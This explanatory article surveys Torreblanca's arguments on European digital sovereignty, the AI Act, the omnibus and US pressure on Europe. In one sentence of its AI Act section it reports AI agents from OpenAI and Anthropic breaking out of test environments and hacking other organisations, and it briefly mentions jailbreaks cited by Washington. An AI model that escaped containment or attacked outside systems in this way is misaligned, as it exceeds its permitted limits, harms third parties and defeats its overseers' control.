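# José Ignacio Torreblanca on European technological sovereignty and the geopolitics of AI

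## Torreblanca's career and his argument that technology is state power

José Ignacio Torreblanca is a Spanish political scientist and newspaper columnist who works at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank on European foreign policy. In recent years he has written mostly about technology. He argues that control of digital technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), gives one state power over another. He also argues that the European Union (EU) depends so heavily on foreign technology, especially American technology, that other governments can use this dependence to change European policy.

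### Career

Torreblanca has a doctorate in political science from Madrid's Complutense University. He is a senior lecturer at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, where he teaches courses on the EU. He has also held a Fulbright scholarship at George Washington University and a postdoctoral fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence, and has been a senior policy fellow at the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. He was the founding director of ECFR's Madrid office from 2008 to 2025. According to ECFR, he is now a distinguished policy fellow in its geoeconomics and technology programme and senior adviser to the Madrid office.

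He was also opinion editor at El País, where he wrote a weekly column and a blog for ten years. Since 2018 he has written a weekly column, "Café Steiner", in the rival daily El Mundo. He received the Salvador de Madariaga Prize for European journalism in 2015.

In 2020 he and Carla Hobbs edited the book *Europe's Digital Sovereignty*. He currently leads the ECFR project "Defending the European Union from Technological Coercion", which combines research with advocacy. Much of his writing on technology also combines the two. It is aimed at governments, ends in recommendations, and relies more on history, examples and other people's figures than on his own data.

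### Terms and laws

Torreblanca uses "digital sovereignty" and "technological sovereignty" interchangeably. In *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology* (2026), a paper for the Spanish defence ministry's Institute for Strategic Studies (IEEE), he adopts the EU institutions' definition of sovereignty as the ability to make decisions about technology according to one's own interests and values, without being coerced through dependence on others. Technological coercion means using such dependence to force a country to change its policy. A Europe that ran on technology others control and could not resist their demands would be what he calls a "digital colony".

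The Brussels effect, a name coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the spread of EU rules abroad because foreign firms want access to the EU market. Interoperability is a requirement that rival services connect, so that people can switch platforms without losing their contacts. His argument also refers repeatedly to a handful of EU laws and proposals:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law and has applied since 2018.
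- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, including duties on harmful content.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains the market power of the largest platforms.
- The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models.
- The digital omnibus is a package of Commission proposals from November 2025 to simplify and soften EU digital laws, the AI Act among them.
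- The anti-coercion instrument allows the EU to take trade and other countermeasures against a state that tries to force a change in EU policy.

### A market regulator among great powers

In July 2021, a few months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, ECFR published *Geo-tech politics*, by Torreblanca and his colleague Ulrike Franke. They welcomed the EU's burst of regulation but thought its governments had missed what was at stake. They argued that technology redistributes power among states. It can extend a country's influence by making it richer, and it can give its armed forces an advantage. It also carries the values and standards of whoever makes it.

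Franke and Torreblanca argue that the EU sees mainly the economic side of technology. They trace this to the EU's origins, when member states kept security and defence for themselves and the Commission became a market regulator that does not think in terms of coercion or relative gain. As examples of governments that do think this way, they point to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which defined its task as making sure that the United States "wins the AI competition" and whose report mentioned China 699 times and Europe 93 times. They also cite China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

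The paper openly states that ownership of a technology becomes a question of survival only when governments take control of the market and use interdependence as a weapon. When markets are open and multilateral rules work, a state need not care who owns a technology, because it can buy what it needs. The case for sovereignty therefore depends more on a judgement about how governments now behave than on any property of AI. The evidence available to the paper in 2021 included American export controls on semiconductors, Washington's campaign against Chinese telecoms suppliers and Xi Jinping's push for independence from global supply chains. A reader who thought these were temporary disputes had little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

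Franke and Torreblanca base their claim that Europeans look at AI through an economic lens on a reading of national AI strategies. By mid-2021, they write, 21 member states had published AI policy documents. Economics ministries or their equivalents had written or led almost all of them, and innovation ministries most of the others. Very few of the documents (the paper names France's) discussed how AI might affect the international balance of power, and even fewer discussed defence. The count of 21 is roughly right. *AI Watch* (2021), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that 20 member states and Norway had published strategies by June 2021, and that seven more member states were in the final drafting phase. The documents are limited evidence of how whole governments saw AI, because an economics ministry will write about the economy, and a government may leave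 questions of power to its defence and foreign ministries. They do show which ministries were in charge of AI policy in most capitals.

### Two kinds of vulnerability

Franke and Torreblanca argue that competition over technology exposes Europe to foreign interference and dependence. Interference can come through disinformation or new military uses of AI. Their paper gives more space to dependence. A state that leads in a technology, or has a monopoly on it, can grant or withhold access and demand that another country change its foreign policy in return. They were already warning that EU members could become "digital colonies".

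The paper's first example is fifth-generation mobile networks (5G). The first Trump administration made the exclusion of Chinese suppliers from European networks a test of the transatlantic alliance, which turned a purchasing decision for telecoms operators into a question of loyalty. The example supports the thesis that technology is political better than it supports the thesis about dependence. According to the paper, Europe had two world-leading 5G suppliers, unrivalled even in the United States, and could have secured its independence fairly cheaply. The open pressure the paper describes came from the United States, an ally that was not selling the equipment.

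According to the paper, undersea cables carry 97 per cent of internet traffic and $10 trillion in financial transactions a day. Huawei, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Facebook had expanded in the market for cables that link Mediterranean countries to Africa and Asia. European firms had responded by forming consortia, but the EU had no overall strategy. Franke and Torreblanca fear that cable operators could read the data that passes through, that damage to a cable could be catastrophic, and that North African and Middle Eastern partners would come to depend on others. These risks follow from who owns the cables, and the paper reports no case of a government using a cable to extract a concession.

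Technical standards create dependence less visibly. A standard is a shared specification that lets equipment from different makers work together, and once an industry has built to it, change is slow and expensive. The United States set most early digital standards. Other countries, with EU support, later moved standard-setting into multilateral bodies, which suited Europe well. Franke and Torreblanca expected the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to split the process again. A year later, Torreblanca and Julian Ringhof reported in ECFR's *The geopolitics of technology* (2022) that Chinese companies had made every proposal for surveillance technology standards submitted to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, between 2016 and 2019.

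According to the 2021 paper, AI was the area where Europe had most to gain. The EU had chosen early to promote "trustworthy" AI, meaning systems that people can rely on not to be biased, illegal or otherwise harmful. The paper argued that if Europe set the standard, its citizens would adopt AI more readily, other countries would follow its rules, and buyers would seek out "AI made in Europe" as a mark of quality. If it did not, other governments or private firms would write the rules and Europe would have to accept them.

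The hope that others will follow European AI rules relies on another Brussels effect, but the same ECFR paper says that the effect "will not easily repeat itself". It explains that the GDPR spread while technology still drew little geopolitical attention, whereas governments and companies now understand how regulation affects power and will resist. The EU would therefore have to win over other countries by diplomacy.

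### The "tech compact"

Franke and Torreblanca proposed that the EU offer partner countries a "tech compact". The EU would use new or upgraded trade agreements to improve access to its digital services market for countries that comply with European standards on data flows, privacy and AI. It would also help their governments and parliaments write matching laws, guarantee funding for connectivity investments, coordinate positions on technical standards in international organisations, and provide packages for cyber security and the protection of democracy. They presented this as a principled alternative to great powers whose offers exploit weakness. The compact would also use leverage, since better access would depend on adopting European rules, but a country that declined would only forgo an improvement, which is milder than losing a service it already relies on.

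The 2022 paper expanded the idea into a "digital diplomacy" strategy and made its aim more precise. Europe should seek "mutually reinforced and shared technological sovereignty with its allies" rather than independence. Those allies included, "first and most fundamentally", the United States. His position has changed most on the United States. In 2021 he and Franke had warned of dependence on non-EU suppliers, "particularly non-democratic states", and wanted a data privacy agreement with Washington so that the two sides could take on China together. By 2026 Torreblanca still described the same mechanism, but he considered Europe more vulnerable to the United States than to China because its ties to American technology run deeper.

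### The lesson from history

The 2021 paper asserts in a sentence or two that technology has always shifted power between states. The 2026 IEEE paper argues the point at length, as does a shorter version, *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* (2025), in the Brazilian *CEBRI Journal*.

Torreblanca traces the link between technology and state power back some seven thousand years. Irrigation and intensive farming produced surpluses that funded bureaucracies, tax systems and professional armies, and states that controlled water became "hydraulic empires". The steam engine and the mechanised textile industry created an industrial bourgeoisie and an urban working class, whose demands brought down the old monarchical order. Later in the nineteenth century, the steamship, the machine gun and quinine made Africa easier to conquer. Qing China failed to adopt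 industrial technology and lost the Opium Wars. He thinks the memory of that defeat still drives Beijing's determination not to fall behind in AI and semiconductors. Japan had to open its ports after American steamships arrived in 1853. From the 1970s, digital technology helped to globalise production, and China rose in the process.

Some steps in this argument are weak. Torreblanca writes that the changes of the First Industrial Revolution "triggered" the American and French revolutions, but in 1776 the steam engine had hardly begun to spread in Britain, and neither the American colonies nor France had industrialised. Britain, which had industrialised, kept its monarchy. The colonial and Asian cases are much stronger because the effect of superior weapons and ships is visible in them.

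Even the strong cases show only that a technological lead can shift power between states. They don't show how large the shift from AI will be or how long a lead in it will last, because Torreblanca picked the technologies that mattered and left out those that disappointed. He wavers on this himself. He predicts that whoever masters AI and the infrastructure behind it will "largely define the rules of the international order", but some pages later he concedes that AI has not yet caused a decisive rupture that would reveal the new character of global power.

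### What he considers new

He does not think that history is simply repeating itself, and names three features that set the present apart.

The first is speed. Torreblanca writes that telephones needed nearly half a century to reach a million users and a century to reach 100 million, while ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, reached a million in five days and 100 million in five months. He cites a Reuters report for this, but *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) gives an estimated 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after launch. It compares ChatGPT with TikTok, which took about nine months, and Instagram, which took two and a half years, not with the telephone. Both versions of Torreblanca's article contain the mistake, but it doesn't weaken his argument, since the correct figure shows even faster growth. The bank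 UBS made the estimate from the web-traffic data of the firm Similarweb. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought it less reliable than a press report of more than 30 million users, which was based on two people who knew the numbers.

A larger problem is that user counts don't measure whether a technology has changed what an economy produces or what an army can do. Millions of people can try a free website in a week, but those changes require organisations to rebuild their work around the technology, which has usually been slow.

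His second feature is cyberspace, which has joined land, sea, air and space as a domain of conflict. He includes in it both attacks on infrastructure and the manipulation of what people read and believe. Both practices predate computers. Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables at the start of the First World War, and wartime propaganda is older still. Attackers can now reach more devices, and do so more cheaply.

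The third feature concerns private companies and gives his conclusion the most support. Railways, banks and car makers were also often private, but a state could in principle nationalise or copy them in an emergency, and in the Second World War governments converted car factories to military production fairly quickly. Torreblanca argues that states today lack the skills, money and time to replace cloud computing, advanced chip factories, undersea cables or low-orbit satellite networks. His main example is Ukraine's reliance on Microsoft, Amazon and the satellite service Starlink in its war with Russia.

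This third point mixes the worry that companies have gained power over governments in general with the worry that these companies are foreign. The US government may be unable to rebuild a cloud provider from nothing, but it can give the provider orders under American law. A European government has much less control over the same company. The second worry is the one that matters for Europe's sovereignty, and it would remain even if the American state owned every one of these firms.

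### Two closed blocs?

Torreblanca argues that governments now judge each new technology by how much power it might give to others and how exposed it leaves their own countries. They care about relative gains, and will accept slower growth at home if it holds a rival back. He uses this logic to explain American export controls, China's drive for self-sufficiency and the EU's talk of sovereignty, and compares it with the Reagan administration's effort in the 1980s to keep digital technology with military uses from the Soviet Union. He expects an "unprecedented" split of the world's technology into at least two large and incompatible blocs, one led by the United States and one by China. Each country can already offer its partners a complete package of technology that leaves out the other's products. He notes that China has exported surveillance technology to more than sixty countries, 36 of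 them members of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

Just before the forecast, Torreblanca writes that the technologies of past revolutions tended to spread widely after an initial phase, and that no state managed for long to deny others the steamship, electricity or nuclear energy. He cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). This pattern is in tension with the forecast, which needs a reason why AI and semiconductors should break it. Torreblanca offers mainly the intentions of the two governments, but earlier governments had such intentions too. Some of his own facts also weaken the forecast. The United States still needs lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML and rare earths from China. China, through investment and industrial espionage, is on what he calls a clear path to convergence in advanced chips, its weakest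 area. He treats copying and espionage during the Cold War as signs that East and West shared one technological system, but does not draw that conclusion from Chinese espionage now. The export figures don't show closed membership either, since a country that buys Chinese cameras can go on using American cloud services.

These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the forecast. Knowledge may spread to both sides while their products, standards and suppliers grow apart, so that each bloc has advanced AI and a third country still has to choose between them. The time that knowledge takes to spread also matters. Torreblanca's technology chapter in ECFR's *Power Atlas* (2021) observes that earlier innovations produced deep inequalities of power before they spread across the world. China, for example, acquired steamships only after the Opium Wars.

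Ding's book poses a harder challenge than Torreblanca's citation of it suggests. It is mainly about how technologies spread within a country. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review roundtable with a reply by Ding, sets out the thesis that power passes to the state that adopts a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across most of its economy, regardless of who invented it. Germany led in chemicals around 1900, but the United States overtook Britain because machine tools spread through its industry. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but still fell behind because American firms used computers more widely. For Europe, this suggests that training engineers and getting ordinary companies to use AI could matter more than owning the models.

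That advice assumes that Europe can keep buying what it does not make. In the roundtable, Daniel Drezner complains that Ding's theory is "devoid of politics". Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards could create bottlenecks, and what happens when governments put up "firewalls" against the spread of a technology. Ding replies that the political questions deserve further study. Torreblanca works on these questions, and his answer depends on how often governments actually cut off access or threaten to, which cannot be determined from the history of steamships and electricity.

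## Europe's technology gap and the effect of AI regulation

In warning about coercion, Torreblanca assumes that Europe is far behind in technology and relies on others for most of it. He and Giorgos Verdi, a policy fellow at ECFR, give figures to support this in *Control-Alt-Deliver* (2024), an ECFR policy brief for the European Commission that took office at the end of that year. The figures come from other organisations, and some are already out of date.

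### The size of the gap

According to the ECFR brief, the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Its share of the world market for information and communications technology fell from 21.8 per cent in 2013 to 11.3 per cent in 2022. The EU has 3 per cent of the world's AI start-ups valued at over $1 billion. If trends continued, 20 per cent of European businesses would use AI by 2030, against an EU target of 75 per cent.

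The unicorn figure comes from the trade association Digital Europe. The other figures originally come from the Commission's 2023 report on the "Digital Decade", the EU's programme of targets for 2030. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it combines laptops, which buyers can get from several countries, with cloud services, which customers may need years to leave. Cloud services give a foreign government much more leverage than laptops do.

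The size of the fall in market share is also uncertain. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, reported a smaller fall in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He found that the EU's share of global technology revenue fell from 22 per cent in 2013 to 18 per cent in 2023, while the American share rose from 30 to 38 per cent. Both estimates show Europe's share falling, but because the market was growing, this doesn't mean that European industry shrank.

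Business use of AI reached the level forecast for 2030 five years early. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 8 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. The 75 per cent target is easier to meet than the brief suggests, because it counts any firm that uses at least one of cloud computing, big data analysis and AI.

Eurostat found that 55 per cent of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 17 per cent of small ones. Its figures count a company that drafts a few texts with a chatbot as a user, so they don't show how much firms have changed their work. But if Jeffrey Ding is right that power follows the spread of a technology through the economy, the share of firms using AI is one of the more important indicators, and it has risen quickly.

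Torreblanca and Verdi's funding comparison is also dated. The ECFR brief notes that American AI firms had received $335 billion, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha struggled to raise $500 million. This compares a whole national industry, over roughly a decade, with two companies. Mistral had already raised €600 million in June 2024, a few months before the brief appeared. In September 2025 it raised another €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The American lead is still enormous, since OpenAI announced a single $40 billion funding round that same year.

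### Three dilemmas

The brief organises its advice around three goals that can get in each other's way: innovation, economic security and influence abroad.

Light regulation may attract investment but leave people's rights unprotected and damage Europe's reputation for ethical technology. Torreblanca and Verdi think Europe can avoid much of this trade-off by fixing its capital markets. They report that €300 billion of European savings goes to the United States each year. Their main recommendation is to complete the capital markets union, a long-running project to remove national barriers to investment, so that pension and insurance funds with €13 trillion in assets can invest more in technology.

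Europe can adopt new technology faster by importing it cheaply, but relying more on the supplier can weaken its economic security. The ECFR brief gives the example of green technology, where buying from China may be the only realistic way to meet climate targets on time. It also cites China's 2023 export restrictions on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. Europe bought 71 per cent of its gallium and 45 per cent of its germanium from China. Torreblanca and Verdi wanted the Commission, within its first 100 days, to propose a Critical Technology Industry Act to attract investment in the components and machinery behind AI, semiconductors and quantum technologies. The Commission did not propose one in that time.

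Europe wants to keep setting standards for others, but governments and companies have become less willing to accept them. The main proposal to address this dilemma about influence is an EU ambassador-at-large for digital affairs, with digital attachés in EU delegations around the world. They would discuss regulation and also help partner countries finance infrastructure, develop language models and use AI.

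Torreblanca and Verdi call their brief optimistic and expect policies that serve several goals at once. They are less clear about which goal to give up when a policy cannot serve them all. Their example of a semiconductor plant in Dresden shows the difficulty. The Commission approved €5 billion in German state aid for the plant, but the main investor is Taiwanese, and officials in Berlin worried about trade with China.

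### Regulation as a form of power

In 2021 Torreblanca hoped that "trustworthy" AI would become a European selling point and a model for other countries. By 2024 he and Verdi thought that the Brussels effect was in many respects "more an artefact of the recent past than a description of today's realities". The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had chosen approaches to AI that they hoped would encourage innovation. In the ECFR brief, Torreblanca and Verdi expected more countries to do the same, some because they lacked the resources to run a law as complex as the EU's.

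South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI framework law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, much as the AI Act does on high-risk systems.

Companies had also become less willing to adapt. Meta and Apple withheld AI products from the European market, citing uncertainty about the rules. Both released them there in the spring of 2025, after a delay of less than a year.

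In late 2025 Torreblanca's emphasis changed, and he described the EU's regulation of technology as "a proof of its strength". In *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* he called the enforcement of digital laws against large companies one of the EU's few instruments of structural power. He added that regulation alone was insufficient, because Europe also needs its own infrastructure to offer credible alternatives.

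These positions are compatible if one distinguishes influence over foreign laws from control over companies that operate in Europe. The EU can lose its influence over foreign laws and still control these companies as long as they want European customers and the Commission is willing to act. Torreblanca doesn't always make this distinction. In November 2025 he warned that softer rules would undermine what makes the European model "globally attractive", though a year earlier he had found that few governments wanted to copy the AI Act.

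Torreblanca discussed the question with Anu Bradford at an online session in January 2026. Aspen Institute España's *European Technological Sovereignty* (2026) summarises the session without attributing points to either speaker. The summary traces the EU's influence to the size of its market, the legitimacy of rules based on rights, and the credibility of enforcement. It suggests that a retreat from the rules could reduce Europe's influence even if the legal changes were small, because companies and governments would expect further retreats. The session did little to test Torreblanca's position, since he and Verdi had already cited Bradford in support of it.

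### The omnibus and the steel tariffs

The Commission published its digital omnibus on 19 November 2025. Five days later EU representatives presented it to their American counterparts. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, dismissed it and linked any reduction of the 50 per cent tariffs on European steel and aluminium to a weakening of the DMA and the DSA. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, called this "blackmail".

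Torreblanca responded in ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* (2025). He accepts that European firms face overlapping obligations and welcomes simplification where rules duplicate each other. But he argues that the omnibus also weakens privacy protections and AI safety rules, as large American companies have long wanted. He thinks the Commission accepted their claim that Europe lags because it regulates too much, when the main causes are barriers inside the single market and the loss of savings and skilled people to the United States. He also complained that there was still no single legal code for companies across the EU, the so-called 28th regime, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced two months later.

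Torreblanca thinks the real failure of European digital policy is weak enforcement. He blames Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, for stalling the GDPR. He calls DSA enforcement slow and inconsistent, and thinks political considerations weaken the Commission's credibility on the DMA. "Stalled" is too strong for the GDPR, since the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. Torreblanca would reply that large companies prefer to pay fines and lobby, so the better test of enforcement is whether they change their behavior.

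He also argues that concessions invite more pressure, and treats Lutnick's demand as proof. But Lutnick wanted changes to the DMA and the DSA, while the omnibus, by ECFR's own list, would amend the GDPR, the Data Act, a cybersecurity directive and the AI Act. The EU had therefore made no concession on the laws Washington cared about most, which President Trump had already attacked in February 2025, nine months before the omnibus. The American reaction shows that softening other rules brought Europe no relief from tariffs, but not that Washington would have asked for less if the Commission had proposed nothing.

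The article discloses funding from Luminate Projects Limited. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, supports groups that campaign for stricter control of large technology companies. It has a position in the dispute, as do the companies that lobby on the other side, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Do the rules explain the gap?

Draghi puts more of the blame on regulation. In his 2024 report, he counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He wrote that innovative companies trying to grow in Europe are "hindered at every stage by inconsistent and restrictive regulations". Compliance is harder for start-ups than for large companies, because a start-up has to pay for lawyers and compliance staff before it has many customers to spread the cost over. Limits on storing and processing data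 also make it harder for AI developers to assemble large training datasets.

Torreblanca and Draghi partly agree on the causes of Europe's technology gap. Both blame fragmented markets and shallow venture capital, and Torreblanca cites Draghi's analysis of these problems. Fragmentation is partly regulatory, because a company that expands across Europe faces different national laws on insolvency, tax and employment, and different authorities applying the same EU law. A single European rule can lighten that burden if it replaces 27 national ones.

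Economists have found substantial negative effects from the GDPR, the only major European digital law old enough to study well. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have had little value or poor data protection, so the fall in new apps is stronger evidence of harm.

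*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. European firms came to store 26 per cent less data and process 15 per cent less than the American firms. The change was equivalent to a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data.

The GDPR also seems to have helped some of the companies that Torreblanca wants regulation to restrain. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers websites used, such as those for advertising and audience measurement. Just after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers and dropped small ones more often than large ones, which increased Google's relative share. Torreblanca's claim that regulation opens markets to new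 firms therefore fits a competition law like the DMA better than a privacy law.

These studies are better evidence of cause than the figures in *Control-Alt-Deliver*, because they compare firms or products affected by the law with others, or track them before and after it took effect. They don't measure what people gained in privacy or explain how the gap began, and their findings can't be applied to the AI Act, which imposes different duties. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant well before the GDPR applied in 2018, and the fall in ICT share shown in the brief runs from 2013 to 2022, before the AI Act existed. Recent EU laws therefore can't have created the American lead, though they may have slowed Europe's efforts to catch up.

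Differences within the EU also suggest that regulation alone does not explain Europe's technology gap. Eurostat found that 42 per cent of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with about 5 per cent of Romanian firms, although both countries apply the same EU digital laws. Those laws may still reduce AI use across the EU, because comparing two countries that both apply them cannot establish how many firms would use AI without them.

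Torreblanca's preferred explanation needs better evidence too. The €300 billion in savings that flows from Europe to the United States each year could explain why European start-ups lack money, but investors could also be sending it there because they see better companies. His figures show where Europe is behind but can't separate the effects of capital, market size, skills and regulation.

### The AI Act in December 2026

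The AI part of the omnibus is now law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the law on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

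High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The new dates for these rules are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of the EU statement on the law's adoption. The law also exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act. It is stricter than before in other areas, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

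Torreblanca's article leaves out a practical cause of the delay, which is that the official technical standards were late. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the high-risk rules, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published one standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Draghi had called for a pause in September 2025 for a different reason, to give the EU time to understand the rules' drawbacks.

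The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo also objects to the changes, but from the opposite side to Torreblanca, because she thinks the Act overregulates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. The final law supports her on one point, since it postpones the high-risk duties but leaves most of them in place.

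Torreblanca's concern about privacy applies more to the other half of the package, which is not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), they want the GDPR to state that developers may process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but whether they may do so legally is disputed. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

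The omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

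In October some lawyers doubted that the AI Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that they could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission goes ahead, it will be enforcing the Act against two leading American companies, as Torreblanca has urged it to do with its digital laws. It is unclear how Washington would respond.

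## Cases of technological coercion and his case for European sovereignty

Torreblanca gives four main cases to support his claim that others already use Europe's technological dependence against it. He sets them out in his 2026 IEEE paper, and *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* repeats them almost word for word. In three cases the US government put pressure on a European government, the EU or an international court based in Europe, and in the fourth a company acted alone.

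### Pressure from Washington

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. Torreblanca writes that the Dutch government made ASML stop exporting the machines to China in direct response to American pressure. He concludes that political decisions abroad can cancel out even the few technological advantages Europe has.

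The pressure was real, but Torreblanca is wrong about which machines were involved. ASML never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld the export licence from 2019. The January 2024 newspaper report he cites is about older deep ultraviolet machines, for which the government had partly revoked a licence. Chinese chipmakers were already buying those, so this later decision did cost ASML sales.

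It is harder to say whether this was coercion. Dutch ministers cited national security and may have shared Washington's fear of Chinese military uses. But the United States also had ways to compel them, since ASML's machines contain American parts and Washington claims authority under its export rules over some foreign goods made with American technology. The case fits Torreblanca's definition only if the Dutch government would have kept allowing the sales without American pressure, and he gives no evidence on that.

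On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on defending American companies from "overseas extortion". In it he told his cabinet to consider tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American technology companies. The White House said in a fact sheet that the DMA and the DSA would face scrutiny. Torreblanca thinks this made explicit an alliance between the White House and the large technology companies, whose executives had attended Trump's inauguration a month earlier.

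The memorandum is the clearest attempt by a government to change European policy, and the later demand over steel tariffs followed the same pattern. But Trump was threatening Europe's exports, not its access to American technology. A Europe with its own cloud companies would still have had steel to sell and would have faced the same threat. The memorandum therefore supports Torreblanca's call for means of retaliation much better than his call for European infrastructure. The Commission also rejects the White House complaint behind the memorandum, that the EU singles out American companies, and says its criteria apply to any company that is large enough. The DMA's strictest duties also bind China's ByteDance and the Dutch-based Booking.

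Also in February 2025, Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, then lost his Microsoft email account. Torreblanca writes that the US government forced Microsoft to withdraw it, and that American companies must "comply first and litigate later". In the 4liberty.eu interview *Is Digital Sovereignty (Still) Possible?*, he describes the danger more broadly, as an American order to "ban services" to the court.

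Microsoft's account is narrower. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft did confirm the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. According to the New York Times report that Torreblanca cites, the company later changed its policies and did not suspend the accounts of four judges whom Washington sanctioned that June. Microsoft apparently had more room to refuse than "comply first" implies. This case still comes closest to his thesis, since an official in Europe lost a basic digital service because of American sanctions.

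The legal scholar Theodore Christakis (2025) writes in *When Governments Pull the Plug* that orders to suspend core digital services are rare and have always been narrow. He adds that Europe accidentally triggered a cut-off itself. After the EU imposed sanctions on the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to the company, then restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court.

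### A company acting alone

In September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory from Russia, Elon Musk restricted their access to Starlink. Torreblanca calls this a turning point for the EU, which saw the consequences of leaving critical infrastructure to foreign companies. He relies on a July 2025 Reuters investigation, in which people familiar with the order said Musk had told staff to switch off coverage in areas including part of Kherson province. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

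Torreblanca adds that Musk justified the decision by citing the risk of nuclear escalation. But Musk's public defence concerns a separate episode near Crimea. In September 2023 he said that Starlink had not been active there, and that he had refused a request to turn it on because SpaceX would have been complicit in "a major act of war". Torreblanca seems to treat the two episodes as one, although refusing to extend a service is a weaker use of power than shutting it off during an offensive.

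Nobody has shown that the US government was behind either decision, and no state was demanding that Ukraine change its policy. The case therefore illustrates the power of a private owner, which calls for different remedies than state coercion does. A government can write guarantees into its contract or hire a second supplier, even another American one, though a second American supplier would not help against an order from Washington.

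### The June 2026 order on AI models

Soon after Torreblanca published his four cases, none of which involves the withdrawal of an AI model, Anthropic withdrew two models. On 12 June 2026 it cut access to its two most powerful, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because the US government had ordered it to block foreign nationals, as Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company suspended the models for everyone.

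According to DW, Washington cited the danger of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic called the problem minor and said rival models shared it. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, when Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that users were getting the models back.

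The order denied Europeans access to the models but demanded nothing of Europe, so it was not coercion. Europeans could also use other models in the meantime, though the best of those were American too. Still, the order shows that a sudden cut-off of AI is plausible. A European ministry that had built its work around one of these models would have lost it overnight, without being able to read the reasons for a decision in which no European took part.

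### From China to the United States

In 2021, Torreblanca called for a joint front with Washington against China. In a 2022 ECFR paper with Ringhof, he was still mainly worried that countries in Africa, Latin America and the Balkans might fall under Chinese or Russian technological influence.

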